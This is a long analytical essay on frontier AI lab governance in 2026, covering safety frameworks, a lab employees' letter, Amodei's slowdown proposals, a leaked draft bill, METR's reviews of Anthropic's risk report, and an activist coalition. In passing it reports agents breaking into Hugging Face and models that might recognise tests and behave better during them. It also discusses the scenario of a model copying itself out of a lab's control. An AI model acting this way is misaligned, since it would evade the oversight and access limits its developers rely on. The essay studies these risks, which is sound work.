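| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the foundation | Its own judgement | Not publicly | Never tried |
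| OpenAI's alignment standards | Altman or someone he designates | A model that falls short in tests | Yes, with GPT-6.1 Astra | Held |
| Anthropic's trust | Five trustees, within limits the founders can change | A dispute over the mission | Not publicly | Never tried |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic's management | A model that may help to make weapons | Yes, in May 2025 | Held |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's management and board | Dangerous ability without matching safeguards | No | Rewritten in 2026 |

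The two safeguards that held were ones that managers applied to their own products, and the business could bear the burden. The labs rewrote two others, which would have burdened a lab heavily only if it succeeded on a very large scale or developed AI with very dangerous abilities, and they did so as that prospect came closer. The three safeguards that failed would have let someone other than the company's managers or owners decide what happened to the technology.

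Goal displacement therefore only partly describes the labs. Their leaders have kept enough of the original aim to withhold a model, build expensive filters and turn away a powerful customer. But they have not kept, or could not get, arrangements that would let someone else force them to give up their place at the frontier. Ten safeguards at three companies are too few to establish a firm rule, and the list depends partly on what the labs chose to publicise. It would omit cases in which an executive quietly overrode a safety team or quietly gave in to one.

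The three safeguards that nobody has tried could also matter more than their record suggests. If Altman expects the Safety and Security Committee to block a model, he may withdraw it first, and the committee will seem to have done nothing. GPT-6.1 Astra might be an example, since OpenAI gave the committee its power to stop releases less than a year before shelving the model. Minutes of the committee's meetings from September 2026 would show whether it played any part in that decision.

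## Whether insiders have changed the rules of frontier AI

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals matching what a safety-minded lab does. The best evidence that they do is that Anthropic published the first safety framework and most of its main rivals then published their own.

### How safety frameworks spread

In a safety framework, a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from the group that became METR. Other companies followed over the next year and a half:

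| Date | Company | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its November summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (in draft) | The Seoul promise fell due |

Mengesha (2026) found in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the three labs' frameworks have a lot in common. Each sets rising thresholds: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each lab tests for early signs that a model is approaching a threshold, keeps monitoring after release and names who makes the decisions. Mengesha also found firm commitments to withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards, though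 Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

Mengesha found that the labs had no plan for acting together. If a model copied itself out of a lab's control but did not go on to improve itself, nobody would know how serious this was, and the frameworks include no agreed response. The labs would have to discuss how to respond for the first time in the middle of the crisis. Other dangerous fields plan joint responses in advance. International health rules, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

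Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud companies and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Mengesha draws on experiments in which players must contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When the players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about where the danger begins.

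The frameworks refer to competitors only in clauses that allow weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

Anthropic's influence best explains the form of the frameworks. OpenAI published its own within three months of Anthropic's and also paired thresholds with safeguards, when it could have given the British government something much vaguer. Government pressure better explains why some companies published theirs in February 2025, just as their promise to do so fell due. A shared interest probably explains why so few companies resisted. Adopting a framework restricts a company very little, because it writes the framework itself, chooses its own thresholds and can change them later.

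Anthropic's influence also reached the other labs through legislation. Anthropic began publishing a safety framework voluntarily, and California and New York now require frontier developers to publish one, as its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic played a key role in California's law, SB 53, when supporting it was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system that would write such state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026).

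### The letter from lab employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these tools ready for later use and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

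*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user made that day. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number from Anthropic was equal to roughly a tenth of its workforce. The list included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

Many signatories had real authority. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, so founders of all three labs signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

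Petitioners usually lack the power to do what they are asking for, but some of these could have slowed their own labs. They explained in the letter that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. With made-up numbers for how good each outcome is for one lab, it looks like this:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
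|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 1 |

A lab gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore race and get one point each, though they could have had three if both had slowed down. If a government imposed a penalty of more than one point for racing, each lab would do better to slow down. A lab that sincerely feared AI would therefore keep racing and ask for a law, which is what these labs have done.

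The same table also describes a price-fixing cartel. The companies would all profit from producing less, but each is tempted to produce more, so they too want somebody to enforce the bargain. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect AI research to speed up and are frightened by that, but it is weaker evidence about why their employers endorsed the letter.

The government's response was mixed. Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials. Amodei said a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for measures similar to his own. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, and neither the accord nor the planned hotline with China comes close to an international system that could slow AI development.

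### Amodei's two plans

In his September essay, Amodei turned the letter's general request into three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law might get in the way.
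- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

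Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, dissented. The government then called the fear of AI a hoax. The rivals committed themselves to little by backing the essay, because two of its three steps would bind nobody until everyone agreed. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

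The November essay was more specific. As Lifland quotes it, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop companies from releasing a model, and from training or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. A suitable agency could make the proposed 60- to 90-day wait much longer. Parekh reports that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and that states could still pass stricter rules.

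Lifland's group has modelled how much time the waiting periods would buy. Its estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement in a model:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
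| Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next main training run would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this modeled estimate is somewhat low. A lab can keep doing research with its existing models while it waits to train a new one.

Anthropic has taken other steps that could put it at a greater disadvantage. It is moving over 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause limits what Anthropic can sell, but the company can still use an unreleased model for its own research after the 14 days.

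Other people were less enthusiastic this time. Terry (2026) described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Lifland supports most of the plan but thinks it is far too modest.

### The bill that Anthropic showed to Congress

Between the two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

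Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each lab and its models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that any override should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. Calvin thought the draft's language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models.

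Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. It could also use up a rare opportunity, because Congress may not return to the subject for years after passing a weak law.

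Mowshowitz was a little less critical, calling the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But because the draft would override so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June, then said it would revise it. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

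### What METR could check

All these plans work only if outsiders can judge whether a model is dangerous. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report gives some idea of how hard that is.

In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less general misalignment. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models might recognise tests more often than researchers believed and behave better during them.

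METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It placed less weight on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

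For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

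METR had much more data for its November review of the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Better access evidently led to a more pointed finding, but it is less clear whether that finding influenced the announcement.

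Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

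The October review counts somewhat against the worry about social ties, since METR harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence even though the company could have blocked publication. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publicly call Anthropic's case inadequate but cannot make the company improve it before training another model.

### Whether the rules bind anyone

A company can change or abandon a framework it writes for itself, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes, so bad publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

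Under SB 53, a company can also amend its framework or write an undemanding one at the start. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first lab to produce a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic, which did the most to spread frameworks, has also shown its competitors how to limit their legal force.

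The government imposed much firmer limits in 2026, using other powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Officials acted with few rules and little transparency. Insiders may still deserve some of the credit or blame for these limits. Axios traces the government's new role as a gatekeeper to April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that experts had missed for nearly two decades.

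Insiders have changed what a frontier lab must publish, and they have probably changed what officials worry about. But labs still get ahead by training more capable models sooner than their rivals. No rule that insiders proposed is publicly known to have forced an unwilling lab to slow down.

### Two readings of the same facts

On a generous reading, the founders reached the top of a field they considered dangerous and are trying to change it. They spread a common safety practice, helped make it law, admitted that they could not slow down alone, and asked the government to restrain them along with everyone else.

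A less generous reading is that insiders are writing rules that suit themselves. The frameworks are flexible and require little of the labs, the letter called for no immediate action, and the plans for slowing down appeared when Anthropic was ahead. The bill would have protected the labs from stricter state laws.

Yandle's approach of judging a rule by its details can help to decide between these readings. It matters who bears the cost, who can enforce the rule, who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear, and which existing rules it would replace. The leaked bill is a good test because Anthropic wrote it for legislators who might have passed it:

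| Question | What would suggest a change to the field | What would suggest protection for the leaders | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The proposer loses at least as much as its rivals | The burden falls mostly on others | Labs pay for testing and reporting, some of which Anthropic already does |
| Who can enforce it? | An agency that can act against a lab's wishes | The labs, or people who depend on them | The government, but only in extreme cases, with evaluators whom the labs may pay |
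| Who must prove their case? | The lab must show that its model is safe | The government must show that it is dangerous | The government must show an imminent risk |
| What happens to other laws? | They stay in force | The rule replaces stricter ones | It overrides some state laws |

The burden of proof is probably the bill's most serious weakness. If an evaluator examined a far more capable model and, like METR in October, could not confidently rule out misalignment, it would have no *imminent* risk to report, and the government would have no grounds to block the model. The bill would therefore be least effective in the situation the safety movement fears most, when a model looks safe but nobody can tell whether it is.

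Anthropic had some respectable reasons for wanting a high bar. The government had recently forced it to suspend two models through a process with few published rules, and a company can reasonably want protection from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic may also have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger, although the FRONTIER Act was already an alternative. Still, the draft fits the less generous reading better, because a company mainly concerned with protecting its business could have written nearly all of it.

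Amodei's November plan differs on most of these points. He would have the government license the evaluators, block models that lack matching improvements in safety, and let states set stricter rules. The plan would also exempt companies behind the frontier, which makes it much harder to explain as self-protection.

However, Amodei has published only an outline, and companies sometimes lobby against policies their leaders support in public. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of doing this. In a post quoted by Axios, he cited its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

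The November essay came six weeks after the bill leaked. Anthropic might have been planning the stronger proposals all along, but it agreed to revise the draft four days after Politico published it, while safety advocates outside the company were publicly attacking it.

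## Whether safety advocates outside the labs remain independent

Anthropic agreed to revise its leaked draft bill after people outside the company publicly attacked the draft. That kind of pressure requires outsiders who are willing to quarrel openly with a lab. Those who rely on the labs for jobs, donations or access to models may decide the risk is too great. If most of the safety movement stays quiet for such reasons, the labs have no real challenger, however many separate organisations the movement contains.

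### How outsiders depend on the labs

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips, according to Transformer, far more than a university can afford, and companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of AI safety research. Pay also draws people away from universities, since the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

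Many people want to work on AI safety. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. But the labs can hire many more people than outside groups can. Anthropic is moving 100 or more technical employees to safety and security work, which is probably more than the entire staff of most safety nonprofits.

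Researchers who take jobs at the labs lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The public therefore needs researchers outside the labs who can publish unfavorable findings without asking a company for permission.

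Most of those researchers are funded by a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, because American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Between January 2024 and late 2025, it gave more than $205 million to groups and individuals working on advanced AI, an amount Anthropic now takes in as revenue in a little over a day. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the movement for being insular, so its funding does not always prevent criticism.

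Some of the donors have also invested in the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, led Anthropic's first funding round. The institute's independence is better protected than most because its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

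Anthropic's rise in value could make this dependence much greater. After the first days of trading, the seven founders' combined stakes were worth more than $140 billion, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If 1% of the promised money went to AI safety, that would be over $1.1 billion, more than five times what Coefficient gave in those two years. Groups that relied on such gifts would be asking for money from people whose fortunes would shrink if AI development stopped. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead.

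The labs also decide who can study their models, because they keep the weights secret. METR, for example, could review Anthropic's risk report only because the company let it see an internal version. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that researchers without such access can feel that their work is less relevant. This may be partly a matter of perception, since some lab employees say they have little more access than academics.

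The labs' interests can also influence what outsiders study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has criticised the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally. He called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". But researchers may just have found the subject promising, and not all the labs favour it. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own interpretability work.

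The same people also move between the labs, the nonprofits and the government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of, served as a trustee of Anthropic, and became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic.

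Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, after leading a team that studied how much was at stake in AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff. This is an ordinary courtesy between employers, but it means that a funder and a company it might need to criticise both read his account of the move before the public did.

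People also leave the labs, and some become their harshest critics. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and Steven Adler left OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Their experience makes them harder to dismiss than campaigners who have never worked at a lab.

How exposed an outsider is depends largely on the kind of work they do:

| Kind of outsider | Main source of income | Need for the labs' cooperation |
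|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, such as METR | Donors, many tied to effective altruism | High, because they need unreleased models and internal data |
| Research nonprofits, such as Redwood Research | Mostly the same circle of donors | Depends on the project |
| Professors | Universities | Depends on the project |
| Campaign groups, such as PauseAI | Donors | Low, because anyone can call for a halt |

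### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published the three-sentence *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it has warned that people could lose control of such systems or use them to gain too much power. They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

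The Center for AI Safety organised it. The centre's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the centre had joined a "rare coalition", but its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said it had led the effort. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November.

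Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three supporting charges, and they are not equally strong:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar conclusion from the company's prospectus.
- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. This is true, but "quietly" is unfair to the change in February, which the company announced and explained at length.
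- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Its leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, which supports the charge, although the company also argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

The website names about 90 of the signatories, roughly half of them current or retired professors. The professors include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Most of the rest run campaign groups, nonprofits or technology companies. One signatory, Geoffrey Irving, had co-written, with Christiano and Dario Amodei, the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety technique.

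Nobody on that list gives METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Coefficient Giving as their employer. Hendrycks has said that some groups agreed with the statement privately but feared for their relationships or funding. This is one person's account of private conversations, and as the organiser he has a motive to believe that support was wider than the signatures suggest.

The list of names is consistent with his claim, because the people on it are mostly those with the least to lose. But there could be innocent explanations for the groups' absence. An evaluator that hopes to judge a company fairly should probably not sign a petition against it. METR's staff may have disagreed with the petition, since they had judged the current risk from Anthropic's models to be low. Employees of these groups could also be among the hundreds of signatories whom the site does not display. The claim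 is hard to confirm because a group would have to say publicly that it had held back for this reason, and a group with such fears would avoid saying so.

The signatories are independent of Anthropic, but some have ties to other AI companies. Hendrycks has advised xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which Igor Babuschkin co-founded. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on freely downloadable models, which Anthropic does not release. Such interests do not make either the signatories' charges or Anthropic's warnings false.

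### The protest and Anthropic's reply

The next day, around a hundred protesters gathered in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Local reporters counted slightly more. Coxon and Krueger both spoke. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the protesters' worries ranged from a financial bubble to labs doing research with powerful models they could not control. Another protest took place in New York.

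The main demand of the protesters at Anthropic's headquarters was a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. Each would be released with a ticket and a court date, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

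More than 530 Anthropic employees had signed the July letter, which publicly asked for help with slowing automated AI development. That is about five times the number of people who came to protest outside the company. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed is much easier than getting arrested, but the comparison suggests that the street campaign is small.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had wanted to show that it was possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that "we remain true to our vision". The spokesperson was restating the strategy that the signatories were attacking, and answered none of the three charges. Amodei came closer to answering them in his November essay, published twelve days after the statement. He promised that Anthropic would wait before using new models for AI research and proposed a law that would bind every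 leading lab, but he did not restore the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

### A common opponent without a common plan

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the argument over AI as a contest among many ideologies rather than two sides. The coalition against Anthropic brought several of them together. Nate Soares, who wants an international halt, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres also signed, despite having argued that people like Soares helped start the race. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, but he added that they all recognised the danger of a company convincing itself that its dominance is good for everyone.

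The parts of the coalition disagree most visibly about what they want instead of Anthropic. The last column is partly inferred from the work the signatories are known for.

| Part of the coalition | Examples among the signatories | What they would broadly prefer |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear extinction | Soares, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI | A halt or strict international limits |
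| Accelerationists | Verdon | Faster development with few limits |
| Open-source developers | Wolf, Matt White of the Open Intelligence Foundation | Models that anyone can download and change |
| Critics of present harms | Rumman Chowdhury, Torres | Companies that answer for the harm their products already do |
| Writers and artists | Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained | Consent and payment for the work used in training |

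If Anthropic answered its critics by publishing the weights of its best model, open-source developers would probably see this as a victory, since the company could no longer control who used it. Soares would see it as a disaster, because nobody could recall the model if it proved dangerous. They would be just as divided over a halt. The signatories avoided such disputes by making no specific demands.

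The coalition's members do share the principle that no company should gain great power by promising to use it well. OpenAI's founders said much the same about Google in 2015, and it led them to build another lab. The principle rules out a dominant Anthropic but doesn't describe how anyone should develop AI, whereas Fligstein and McAdam expect a challenger to have some idea of how to organise the field differently. Fligstein and McAdam also think a field is more likely to be transformed when opposition is nearly united, but this coalition united against only one incumbent. If it persuaded researchers and customers to leave Anthropic, many would go to OpenAI or Google, and the rules of the field would stay the same.

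Several groups within the coalition do have their own programmes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. PauseAI wants an international pause in training the most powerful systems. Stop AI and the protesters in San Francisco want to ban self-improving AI. Each proposal would change how all the labs compete, so these groups fit the definition of a challenger much better than the coalition as a whole does.

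The ban on self-improvement is the narrowest of these demands, but its supporters would need to define what it covers. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. If the ban covered only systems that design their successors with no human involvement, a lab could keep a few people in charge and go on nearly as fast. If it covered every use of AI in AI research, it would forbid much of the labs' daily work. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days addresses the same problem by limiting how soon a new model can help build the next one, without specifying how much of the work a human must do.

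### Whether outside pressure helps insiders

Sociologists have found that radicals sometimes strengthen moderates, but nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening in AI. The best evidence is a few cases in which a lab changed its position after outsiders criticised it.

Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest case, because the criticism was specific and the response came within days. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, defended the draft, which Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices, as a translation of its published ideas into legal language. He said it omitted some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had answered particular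 objections but missed what was wrong with the bill as a whole. So outsiders won a concession, but Anthropic did not admit that they were right. It also answered critics who discussed clauses with it, such as Nathan Calvin, and not those who wanted it to shut down.

Coxon's resignation is harder to interpret. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Within a week, the heads of several labs had called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes a surge in public attention to Coxon's posts and the executives' statements together. But lab employees had already published the July letter, and Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. Coxon may have made it easier for insiders to say what they already believed.

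The November statement had no visible effect on investors. Anthropic's shares rose the next day and later fell around the time worries about AI companies in general were pushing down the wider market. Amodei's stricter plan came after the statement, but he could have been writing it for weeks.

Independent outsiders can help insiders less directly, by making their warnings more credible. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three popular explanations for why the labs talk about extinction: to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to get rid of smaller competitors. Alexander first answers that experts with no ties to the labs are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, mostly academics without a company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance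 that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The survey is good evidence that the fear does not depend on being paid by a lab. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular campaign, because someone can put the risk at 10% and still oppose a halt. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

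The argument works only while the outsiders are independent. If Anthropic's shareholders came to fund most safety research, a sceptic could dismiss the academics' warnings along with the company's. Insiders who want the public to believe them therefore have a selfish reason to want critics they do not pay.

Outsiders could also harm insiders somewhat. A politician who hears that the safety movement has rejected Anthropic may take Amodei's proposals less seriously, even those that most of the movement would support. But campaigners who publicly disown Anthropic also deny it the kind of cover that Bruce Yandle's Baptists gave bootleggers, a respectable reason for a law that both groups wanted. This should make a weak bill written by the company harder to pass. It need not hurt a strict bill, because the campaigners could endorse that bill themselves.

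### One movement or two

Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Yet in the same four-month period, the organisation he co-founded had helped to organise the July letter, which Amodei and hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed.

Soares and Amodei still agree that AI is dangerous. In an essay posted as So8res, Soares complains that Anthropic does not act sensibly given what its own leaders say they believe. He could not make that complaint about Verdon, who does not accept the danger. Amodei and the protesters also agree that AI's growing role in building AI is the main thing to restrict, although Amodei wants a delay and the protesters want a ban. Soares's fears and the regulation he wants are closer to Amodei's than to those of many people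 who signed the statement with him.

Safety advocates inside and outside the labs no longer agree on who their allies are or which tactics are legitimate. Fligstein and McAdam consider agreement on both part of what holds a field together. Many insiders see working at a lab as a way to reduce the danger, but Stop AI thinks such work justifies blocking the front door. The advocates disagree more deeply about values. Williams thinks effective altruists are too willing to hand the future over to AI, and Hendrycks argued in an essay that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Such suspicions would make it hard for them to cooperate even if they agreed about the risks.

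On balance, safety advocates inside and outside the labs still form one movement at the end of 2026, because both groups would probably support a law that slowed every leading lab. The outside group is small, but it is a real challenger. It has its own demands, needs nothing from the labs, and includes at least one organisation with substantial money from elsewhere. The evaluators and research nonprofits between the two groups are much more exposed to pressure from the labs and their shareholders. A serious bill to halt frontier training would test the movement's unity, because insiders would have to decide whether to support a law that closed down their own work.
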